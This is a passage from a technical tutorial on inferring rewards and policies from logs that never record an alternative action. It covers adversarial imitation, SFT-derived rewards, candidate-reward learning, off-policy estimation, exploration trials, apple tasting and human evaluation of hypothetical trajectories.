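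The method can also infer rules that don't exist. If a driver prefers a scenic road, or has never heard of the 7 km route, the method will treat that route as forbidden. It makes the same mistake with the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts.

When a log contains only A, the method requires B's cost to be known. If A costs 10, B costs 7 and both achieve the same goal, a competent chooser who always takes A must have some reason to avoid B. In the running example, B's reward is unknown, so the learner has no evidence that the system gave anything up by choosing A.

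### Treating the learner's attempts as negatives

Adversarial imitation, the family of methods that includes GAIL and adversarial IRL, doesn't require known costs. Training alternates between the learner and the classifier that compares its attempts with the demonstrations, called the discriminator. If $D(x,y)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that answer $y$ to question $x$ is a demonstration, a common choice of reward is

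$$\log D(x,y)-\log\bigl(1-D(x,y)\bigr).$$

With equal numbers of demonstrations and attempts, the most accurate discriminator assigns an answer the value $D=p_E/(p_E+p_L)$, where $p_E$ and $p_L$ are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner give that answer. The reward is then $\log(p_E/p_L)$, which is positive for answers the demonstrator gives more often than the learner does.

As with GAIL in the previous section, the learner's good attempts still count as negatives. Suppose a question has two correct answers, P and Q, and a wrong answer W. The demonstrator always gives P. The learner gives P and Q 40% of the time each and W 20%. P's reward is $\log(1/0.4)$, or about 0.9, while Q and W both get minus infinity because the demonstrator never gives them. Treating the attempts as unlabelled can reduce this error. When every demonstration is A, any attempt at B is treated the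 same as W, however good B is.

SPIN, a related method for language models, trains a model to prefer each demonstration to its own answer to the same question. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, point out that the demonstration is not always better. They applied SPIN to a Mistral-7B model already trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard method of making demonstrated answers more probable. The model's average across four benchmarks fell from 30.0 to 28.3.

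Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, got better results from SPIN with different training data. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred SPIN's answers to the SFT model's in 51% to 59% of comparisons across four models, including a version of Mistral-7B. So the mistaken negatives don't always outweigh the useful ones.

### Sorting attempts by their final answers

A discriminator may also learn to recognise the expert's writing style instead of good reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called R-AIRL. The method labels an attempt as positive if its final answer matches the one in the demonstration, and as negative otherwise. It also adds demonstrations with deliberate errors to the negatives, so that the expert's style appears among both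 the positives and the negatives.

The discriminator scores tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time. Fanconi and colleagues tried scoring every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last token of each solution. They compared the resulting models with SFT on school mathematics (GSM8K), mixed science questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in one attempt.

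| Questions | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, last token | R-AIRL, every 15 tokens | R-AIRL, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
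| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

Scoring only the last token beat SFT in seven of the nine rows. It did worse than SFT with Llama on the two sets of questions other than GSM8K. The gains were about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K and at most 2 points elsewhere. Most of the scores have a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

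The version that scored every token was the least reliable. The researchers attribute this to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

The reward can also improve a model's answers after training. When Fanconi and colleagues generated 16 solutions to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose in 26 of 27 cases. They then planted single errors in correct GSM8K solutions. With every token scored, the reward fell most sharply within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. This shows that the reward responds to some reasoning errors, although the discriminator had also trained on corrupted solutions.

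R-AIRL sorts attempts into correct and incorrect by comparing their answers with the demonstrations. This works well when each question has one short correct answer, but sorting essays this way would be much harder. The method also doesn't help when the log contains only action A, because every attempt that ends in B would count as a mistake.

### How supervised fine-tuning lowers other answers

SFT has no explicit negative examples, but it still lowers the probability of answers that nobody demonstrated. A language model turns a score $z_a$ for each option into a probability with the softmax formula

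$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Training on a demonstrated option $y$ raises $\log\pi(y)$. The slope with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(y)}{\partial z_a}=\mathbf 1[a=y]-\pi(a),$$

where $\mathbf 1[a=y]$ is 1 for the demonstrated option and 0 for the rest. So the demonstrated option's score rises, and every other score falls in proportion to that option's current probability.

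Suppose a model gives actions A, B and C a probability of one third each, and the demonstration is A. One training step of size 1 raises A's score by 2/3 and lowers the other two by 1/3. A's probability rises to 58%, and B's and C's each fall to 21%, even if B is excellent and C is terrible.

In a neural network, the answers share parameters, so training on one answer can also make similar answers more likely. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so any increase for the demonstrated answer lowers the total probability of the other answers.

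### Getting a reward from a fine-tuned model

The probabilities of a fine-tuned model can serve as a reward. Li and colleagues prove that SFT is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning if later tokens count as much as earlier ones and the method puts no extra penalty on the reward. The state $s$ is the question and the tokens so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. The recovered reward is then the one given earlier for a noisy chooser, without discounting. When we add it up over a whole answer, every state's value $V$ except the first cancels:

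$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\text{total reward}-V(s_0).$$

Since $V(s_0)$ depends only on the question, the recovered reward ranks complete answers in the same order as the fine-tuned model's probabilities. It is one reward in the feasible set, and it contains no information about an answer beyond what the model has learned.

Using the log-probability directly as a reward encourages short answers, because every extra token adds a negative number. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability from an earlier copy of the model, saved halfway through SFT:

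$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a\mid s).$$

A token whose probability rose from 20% to 40% in the second half of training gets a reward of about 0.7, and one whose probability fell from 40% to 20% gets about −0.7. In one example, the researchers changed an overtime multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct calculation, and the wrong digit got a low reward.

Four models were fine-tuned on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained further with this reward on the same questions. GPT-4o preferred the new answers to those of the SFT model 55% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Without the halfway copy, the new answers lost in eleven of twelve comparisons.

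Li and colleagues also prove that increasing this reward improves the true objective if the error in the reward is small enough. This requirement is strict for long answers. If an answer can have up to 500 tokens and the error can be up to 0.01 per token, the total recovered reward must rise by more than 10 before the theorem guarantees any improvement.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar reward but compare the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained model. They score each answer as a whole and can train on new questions that have no demonstrated answers. On Mistral-7B, their method raised the average over four benchmarks from 30.0 to 32.4, while continuing SFT for more rounds lowered it to 24.2. Llama3-8B followed 41% of instructions, up from 28%, but its accuracy on graduate-level science questions with step-by-step reasoning fell from 26% to 18%.

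They also tried scoring each token separately, which caused problems with answer length. Li and colleagues got their best results from token-by-token rewards, perhaps because their baseline was already halfway through fine-tuning.

These gains occur even though the reward comes from the same demonstrations used for SFT. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to training on the model's own answers. Like SQIL's trials in the car-racing game, this training can correct mistakes that imitation alone leaves in place. The reward also generalises what the model learned from the demonstrations to new questions.

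None of this provides evidence about an action that the demonstrations never include. Suppose every demonstration is A, and the model's probability of A was 50% before fine-tuning, 90% halfway through and 99% at the end. With the halfway copy as the baseline, A's reward is about 0.1 and B's is about −2.3. With the pretrained model as the baseline, the rewards are about 0.7 and −3.9. B's reward depends on the baseline and the length of training, and would be the same if B were the better action.

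### A limited list of candidate rewards

So far, the learner has had to either treat undemonstrated answers as bad or guess which ones resemble the demonstrations. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the learner has a list of possible rewards, one of which is true. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* calls this the reward-class assumption, and it allows the demonstrator to choose among good answers in any way.

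The usual alternative, the demonstrator-class assumption, is that the learner has a list of possible demonstrator policies, and the reward can be anything. For mathematics problems, this list describes how particular students might write a solution, whereas a list of rewards describes what might make a solution correct.

If the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a reward class is weaker than assuming a policy class. We can convert any list of policies into a list of rewards that is at most as long, by giving each policy a reward that is 1 for every answer the policy might produce and 0 for all others. Converting rewards into policies is much harder, because even one reward with two correct answers to a question allows infinitely many correct demonstrators, who can mix the two answers in any proportion.

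Maximum likelihood picks the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability, as SFT aims to do. It works well with a short list of policies that includes the demonstrator's. Joshi and colleagues show that it can fail with a short list of rewards. In both of their examples, the demonstrator always gives the same answer.

In one example, the list has two rewards. Under the first, only A is correct, and under the second, both A and B are correct. The first reward is the true one, so every demonstration is A. The second reward allows a policy that answers A to every question in the demonstrations and B to every other question. This policy gives the demonstrations a probability of 1, the maximum, so maximum likelihood may choose it. If most future questions are new, the policy will nearly always be wrong.

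We could try to prevent this by considering only policies that choose evenly among all the correct answers. Suppose there is one question, and the list contains a reward with 10 correct answers and another with 11. Only one answer is correct under both, and the demonstrator always gives that one. If the reward with 11 correct answers is true, the probabilities of $m$ demonstrations under the two policies are

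$$\left(\tfrac1{10}\right)^m\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\tfrac1{11}\right)^m.$$

Maximum likelihood always picks the policy with 10 answers, which is right only 10% of the time, while repeating the demonstrated answer would have been right every time. More demonstrations make maximum likelihood favour the wrong policy more strongly.

### Learning without finding the true reward

The method that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight for each candidate reward. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the demonstrator is always correct, it works like this:

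1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the candidates that count each possible answer as correct, and give the answer with the highest total.
3. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set the weight of every candidate that counts it as wrong to zero.
4. Among the remaining candidates, double the weight of those that count the learner's own answer as wrong.

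The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. Step 4 nevertheless limits the number of mistakes. Because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, the weight added in step 4 can't exceed the weight removed in step 3, so the total never rises above its starting value, the number of candidates $|\mathcal R|$. The true reward's weight doubles with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes,

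$$2^M\le|\mathcal R|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le\log_2|\mathcal R|.$$

With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, no matter how many questions it sees. A simple majority vote without the doubling can make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of candidates.

To get a policy for future use, the learner goes through $m$ demonstrations once and saves the policy it used at each step. It then answers each new question with one of the saved policies, chosen at random. For this version, Joshi and colleagues use a gentler update, given below, that also handles rewards between 0 and 1. If the demonstrator $\pi_E$ is always optimal, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

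$$V(\pi_E)-V(\hat\pi)\le\frac{16\log_2|\mathcal R|+12\log_2(2/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the right side is about 0.022. For a million candidates it is about 0.038. The number of possible answers doesn't matter, which is important for language models because a question can have an enormous number of acceptable answers.

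If the demonstrator may fall short of the best policy by up to $\Delta$, the bound gains a further term:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{6\Delta\bigl(8\log_2|\mathcal R|+6\log_2(2/\delta)\bigr)}{m}}.$$

With $\Delta=0.12$, the shortfall of "always A" in the running example, the bound for 1,000 candidates and 10,000 demonstrations rises to about 0.20.

A straightforward version of the method stores a weight for every candidate, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a reward model. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to approximate the method for large neural networks.

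### When every demonstration is A and a candidate favours B

The bound guarantees that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, but not that it will find the true reward. Suppose there are three candidates, and the learner breaks the initial tie by answering B.

| Candidate reward | Weight at the start | Weight after the learner answers B and sees A |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is correct | 1 | 2 |
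| Only B is correct | 1 | 0 |
| Both are correct | 1 | 1 |

A now has a total weight of 3 and B has 1, so the learner answers A. A is correct under both remaining candidates, so the weights and the learner's answer never change again. The learner matches the demonstrator but hasn't found out whether B is also correct.

If the demonstrator may be suboptimal, one demonstration of A is no longer enough to eliminate a candidate that favours B. The gentler update multiplies each candidate's weight by

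$$(1+\gamma)^{\,r(x,*)-r(x,\hat y)}\,(1-\gamma)^{\,r(x,*)-r(x,y)},$$

where $r(x,*)$ is the highest reward available under that candidate, $\hat y$ is the learner's answer, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the update. A candidate loses weight when the demonstrated answer is poor under it, and gains weight when the learner's answer is.

In kind 2 of the running example, the true rewards are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, a candidate with these rewards has its weight multiplied by 0.92 whenever the learner answers A and by 0.81 whenever it answers B. After 100 demonstrations of A in kind 2, its weight is below 0.0002. A candidate that favours A never loses weight, so if the list contains one, the learner will eventually settle on A.

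This result doesn't contradict the theorem. The demonstrator's policy, "always A", is worth 0.56, and a learner that copies it has no shortfall, even though the best policy is worth 0.68. Because the learner doesn't know which candidate is true, it has to do nearly as well as the demonstrator under all of them, including those in which B is useless.

The learner can do better than the demonstrator if the list excludes those cases. Suppose every candidate gives A the higher reward in kind 1 and B the higher reward in kind 2. The gentler update reduces weights in kind 2, but B still has the higher weighted reward there. The learner therefore adopts the 0.68 policy without ever seeing a demonstration of B, and all the evidence for B comes from whoever wrote the list.

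## Collecting evidence on the missing action and checking the policy

Direct evidence about B has to come from requests where the system took B and somebody recorded the result. Older logs may contain such requests. If they don't, the system has to try B, or people have to judge what B would do.

### Variation hidden in old logs

Suppose the system in the running example replaced an earlier version that always took B, and the company still has the earlier version's last 200 records, 120 of kind 1 and 80 of kind 2. Neither version chose at random, but the action depended only on whether a request came before or after the upgrade. Strehl and colleagues show that an analyst can treat the combined log as the work of one policy that took B at random a sixth of the time, if requests came from the same distribution throughout.

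Their estimate of the value of a new policy $h$ is

$$\hat V(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,h(x_i)=a_i}\frac{r_i}{\max\{\hat\pi(a_i\mid x_i),\,\tau\}},$$

where $\hat\pi(a\mid x)$ is the share of requests with context $x$ that got action $a$ over the whole period. The threshold $\tau$ stops a rare action from getting an enormous weight.

Suppose B succeeded in 60 of its 120 requests of kind 1 and 40 of its 80 of kind 2. To evaluate the policy "A in kind 1, B in kind 2", the analyst multiplies A's 480 successes in kind 1 by 6/5 and B's 40 successes in kind 2 by 6. Dividing the total of 816 by the 1,200 rows gives 0.68, the true value. With $\tau=0.25$, B's weight drops from 6 to 4 and the estimate falls to 0.61.

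A high threshold $\tau$ therefore undervalues rare actions, but a low one magnifies errors in $\hat\pi$, because an error of $\varepsilon$ can shift the estimate by $\varepsilon/\tau$. In the advertising data described earlier, lowering $\tau$ from 0.05 to 0.01 raised the learned policy's estimated click rate from 0.0132 to 0.0193.

Anything else that changed at the same time as the upgrade can bias the comparison. If requests of kind 2 used to be easier, B's old success rate will overstate how well B would do now, and we can't detect this from the log because A was not in use then. Several switches back and forth would give better evidence than one.

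The available actions can also change. Strehl and colleagues describe a two-day log in which a good ad runs out of budget after the first day and a worse ad replaces it. If the analyst tests policies on the second day but computes $\hat\pi$ from both days, the estimate for the old system is twice its true value, and the estimate for a policy that always shows the better ad is zero.

The hardest case is a system that dropped B because of B's results. Suppose B succeeds half the time, and an engineer uses it until its first failure and then switches to A for good. B's recorded success rate is 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, 2/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average of these rates is about 0.31, although B's true rate is 1/2. Strehl and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that the old policies did not depend on the data under analysis. They add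 that no estimator can work in general when past policies reacted both to earlier results and to the current context.

### How many trials, and what they cost

If no old version took B, the engineer can run a trial. After $n$ trials of an action with success rate $p$, the usual 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ on either side of the observed rate. Setting this margin to 0.1 gives

$$n=p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{0.1}\right)^2.$$

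The result is largest at $p=0.5$, where it is about 96. A margin of 0.05 would take four times as many.

Any reward lost by trying B instead of A depends on the reward A would have produced on the same requests. The expected-change row below uses B's true rate of 0.5. The other two rows use only A's rates and the limits of the reward scale, so the engineer can calculate them in advance.

| Change in successes from 96 trials of B | Kind 1 | Kind 2 |
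|---|---|---|
| Expected | −29 | +29 |
| If B always fails | −77 | −19 |
| If B always succeeds | +19 | +77 |

The trial in kind 2 is the obvious one to run first. It risks 19 successes, and if it leads the system to switch kind 2 to B, the system gains 120 successes per 1,000 requests.

The system should choose the trial requests at random, so that B doesn't get the easy ones, and record the probability it used. If it tries B on 10% of requests, it needs about 2,400 requests in total to collect 96 trials in kind 2. The other 90% provide new records of A, which show whether A's old success rates still hold.

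A margin of 0.1 is often more precise than necessary for the decision. In kind 2 the engineer only wants to know whether B's rate is above 0.2. If B's rate is near 0.5, a margin of 0.3 is enough, and the formula gives about 11 trials, although it is only a rough guide for such small samples. Since nobody knows B's rate beforehand, it makes sense to decide when to stop based on the results as they come in.

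### Exploring only what the log lacks

*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of this kind. The method treats an action's reward model as known if the log contains enough records of that action. For every other action, it keeps a range of plausible rewards and uses the top of the range as the action's score. The learner takes the action with the highest score and collects a new reward only if that action's reward model is not already known.

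In the running example, A is known and B's range starts at 0 to 1, so the learner tries B first in both kinds of request. In kind 1, where B is worse, B's upper limit soon drops below A's 0.8 and the learner returns to A. In kind 2, B's upper limit stays above A's 0.2, so the learner keeps B. The limits have to be wider than the ordinary 95% interval because the learner checks them after every request.

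Tran-The and colleagues simulated a problem with 20 actions. When the reward models for 12 of them were known in advance, a refined version of the method needed about 20% as many new rewards as a learner that ignored the log. This version also skips a trial when the log already contains a good enough result for the same context. However, the researchers made the "known" models by adding small errors to the true ones, so the simulation assumed that learning from the log had gone well.

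On three classification data sets, they had to learn these models from the data. The basic method did about as well as ignoring the log, because the data were too sparse. The refined version had the lowest error on all three. The restricted offline policy of Sachdeva and colleagues did worst, but it was the only method that could not collect new rewards.

The bound on the total loss is the sum of two parts. The first grows with the square root of the number of trials. The second is the error in the known models multiplied by the number of times the learner relies on them, and it never levels off because the learner has stopped checking the actions those models cover. An engineer who uses this method should still sample A's rewards occasionally.

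### When only one action reveals its outcome

Trials help only if the outcome is visible. Readers can report whether a message that a mail filter delivered was spam, but few check the messages it blocked. Researchers call this problem apple tasting, after an inspector who learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it. The lender in the first section faces the same problem, since only approved applicants can repay or default.

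A learner that starts by rejecting may never correct itself. Suppose a lender approves groups whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, and its first estimate for one group is 30% when the truth is 90%. It rejects the whole group, never observes whether they would have repaid, and so never revises the estimate. If it had made the opposite error, defaults would soon have lowered the estimate.

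The remedy is to accept some items that look bad. Let a learner reject as usual, but accept each item it would have rejected with probability $q$. Over $T$ items this adds at most $qT$ wrong acceptances on average. Each wrong rejection now repeats about $1/q$ times before a test acceptance exposes it. If the learner would have made $M$ wrong rejections with full feedback, the two costs add up to

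$$qT+\frac{M}{q},$$

which is smallest at $q=\sqrt{M/T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{MT}$. With 10,000 items and $M=1$, the learner should test 1% of its rejections, at a cost of up to 200 mistakes.

In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) assume that the learner has a list of candidate rules, that one of them is always right, and that items arrive in the worst possible order. They prove that the number of mistakes can then grow in only three ways. The table gives an example of each, assuming unlimited kinds of apple.

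| Growth in mistakes | Example | Expected mistakes over 10,000 apples |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exactly one kind is bad | At most 1 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt T$ | Exactly one kind is good | Between about 12 and 201 |
| Proportional to $T$ | Any combination of kinds may be good | About 5,000 |

In the first row, the learner accepts everything until it tastes the bad kind. In the second, if there are 100 kinds of apple and each appears 100 times, tasting every kind once leads to about 100 mistakes. But rejecting a kind without tasting it leads to 100 mistakes if that kind is the good one. With full feedback, the learner would have needed only one mistake. It makes the rest because it doesn't see whether the apples it rejects are good.

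Testing rejections at a fixed rate wastes effort on items whose quality is no longer in doubt. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, study Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of model parameters from the learner's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Suppose a bank can investigate card payments, and each investigation costs 1 while letting a fraud through costs 10. The bank should then investigate when the chance of fraud exceeds 10%. If the bank is sure the chance is 2%, a draw will almost never exceed 10%. If its estimate is 2% but very uncertain, some draws will exceed 10%, and the bank will investigate those payments and learn from the results.

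Grant and Leslie prove that the expected loss compared with perfect knowledge grows no faster than $\sqrt{dT\log T}$, where $d$ is the number of features in the model. Practical approximations also beat earlier methods in their simulations.

In the running example, if every success rate for B is equally plausible at first, the first draw exceeds A's success rate with probability 0.2 when that rate is 0.8, and with probability 0.8 when it is 0.2. The learner therefore starts with the minimax-regret mixture and adjusts it as results for B come in.

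### Choosing which item to test next

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner see all $n$ items first and choose their order. A company hiring staff can do this, because it can read every application before deciding whom to interview next.

Choosing the order in which applicants are interviewed can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose every applicant above some unknown test score would do well and everyone else would do badly. If applicants arrive in the worst order, with arbitrarily fine differences in score, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of applicants. A company that picks the order can interview from the highest score down and stop at the first unsuitable applicant, making only one mistake.

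Devale and colleagues find four possible growth rates: constant, unbounded but at most proportional to $\log n$, roughly $\sqrt n$, and proportional to $n$. One of their algorithms works as follows:

1. Discard every candidate rule under which only a few of the remaining items are good. If the true rule is among them, rejecting everything that remains will cost few mistakes.
2. Accept the item that is good under the largest number of surviving rules.
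3. Observe the outcome, discard every rule that predicted it wrongly, and repeat until no rules or items remain. Reject any items left over.

Every wrong acceptance eliminates a large share of the candidate rules. The number of mistakes is at most $2\sqrt{vn\log n}+1$, where $v$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how varied those rules are. Choosing the order doesn't always help this much. If exactly one kind of apple is good and each kind appears many times, the number of mistakes still grows at a rate of about $\sqrt n$.

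### Asking people to judge hypothetical behaviour

All these methods accept some bad outcomes as the price of learning. This is unacceptable if trying B might injure someone. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe an alternative from DeepMind called ReQueST, which asks a person to judge imagined behaviour before the system acts. It has three stages:

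1. Train a simulator on recorded behaviour, so that it predicts what follows each action.
2. Generate imagined trajectories, ask a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and train several reward models on the labels. Repeat until the person is satisfied with the models' predictions.
3. Run a planner that uses the simulator to look ahead and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

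The full paper, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, explains how to choose the trajectories. In each round, the method looks for one trajectory on which the reward models disagree most, one with the highest predicted reward, one with the lowest, and one unlike anything labelled so far. The second is a check for behaviour that the models wrongly rate as good. Each search maximises

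$$J(\text{trajectory})+\lambda\log p(\text{trajectory}),$$

where $J$ measures the quality sought and $p$ is the trajectory's probability under the simulator. A larger $\lambda$ gives more realistic trajectories.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal and later started from the corner near the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on behaviour in the training environment recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. In these tests, a program with access to the true rewards gave the feedback in place of a person. The simulators learned from random behaviour, which could be dangerous in the real world.

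*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying not to fall off its edge, and another 10 hours drawing curves to rate each moment of imagined trajectories. The resulting agent ate an average of two of the arena's three apples. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but fell at least 900 times while learning. Across arenas of different sizes, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and every fall during its training was a contractor's mistake. When the researchers removed the runs with falls from the simulator's data, the agent was about as safe as before.

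The simulator did not need examples of falls because the contractors' runs showed how movement works near the edge. Rahtz and colleagues warn that some dangers have no such border zone. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the instant it lets go. The method also relies on people recognising unsafe states.

Later researchers have tried to ask less of people. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) point out that ReQueST's repeated searches are slow and keep the person waiting. In their method, DROPJ, the person plays inside the simulator for a few minutes and deliberately makes dangerous mistakes. The person then compares pairs of clips from this session and says whether each clip was safe.

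Training treats a preference as stronger when the reason for it is safety. If one clip is unsafe, the reward model's target is a 100% preference for the other. If both are safe and the person just likes one better, the target can be 75%. In the noisy-choice model used earlier, a total reward difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, gives a 75% preference, while training toward a 100% target keeps increasing the difference. In driving games with real users, such reasons could make the agent safer, though sometimes slower or less safe in another way.

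Kazantzidis and colleagues say that the simulator's data should include past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers. This matters most when the log contains only A. The simulator then has no data on B, so a person who judges its pictures of B is judging guesses about what B does.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make this limit precise. They also ask people to compare trajectories generated by a simulator trained on a fixed log. For a simpler version that asks about recorded trajectories, they bound the policy's shortfall by the sum of two terms. More answers shrink the first term but not the second, which depends on how much data the simulator was trained on and how well the log covers the best policy.

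Human judgment is therefore most useful when people know something about B that the log lacks, or when B leads to familiar states and another source shows how often it does. In the earlier hospital example, people can know that stable patients are better off without knowing how many patients treatment B would stabilise.

### Checking a finished policy

Whichever method produced the policy, five checks show how much of it rests on evidence about B:

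1. Count the records of B in each context. If there are none, B's score there came from an assumption or from other contexts. A few records are only slightly better, since three successes in three trials are still compatible with a success rate of 37%.
2. Add a constant to every recorded reward and retrain. As explained earlier, a changed policy points to an assumed reward for B, unless actions affect the length of an episode. A method that simply forbids B will pass this check.
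3. Retrain on the three kinds of wrong reward described earlier. If the resulting policies do much worse on the real task, the recorded rewards mattered. Otherwise they may have contributed little.
4. Compare the policy with always taking A on the same new requests. If it earns less, keep A. If it earns the same because it never takes B, the learner has only reproduced the old system. A higher result is convincing only if it includes real outcomes of B.
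5. Report bounds beside any point estimate. If the range for the improvement over "always A" includes zero, the data can't rule out that the new policy is no better.

In the running example, from the log alone, the value of "A in kind 1, B in kind 2" could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.88, while the value of "always A" is 0.56. Suppose 96 trials of B in kind 2 then produce 48 successes. B's success rate there is now between about 0.4 and 0.6, so the policy's value is between 0.64 and 0.72 if A's averages are accurate. Even the lowest value in that range is higher than 0.56, so the engineer can switch kind 2 to B. The system should keep A in kind 1 for now, because B has not been tried there.
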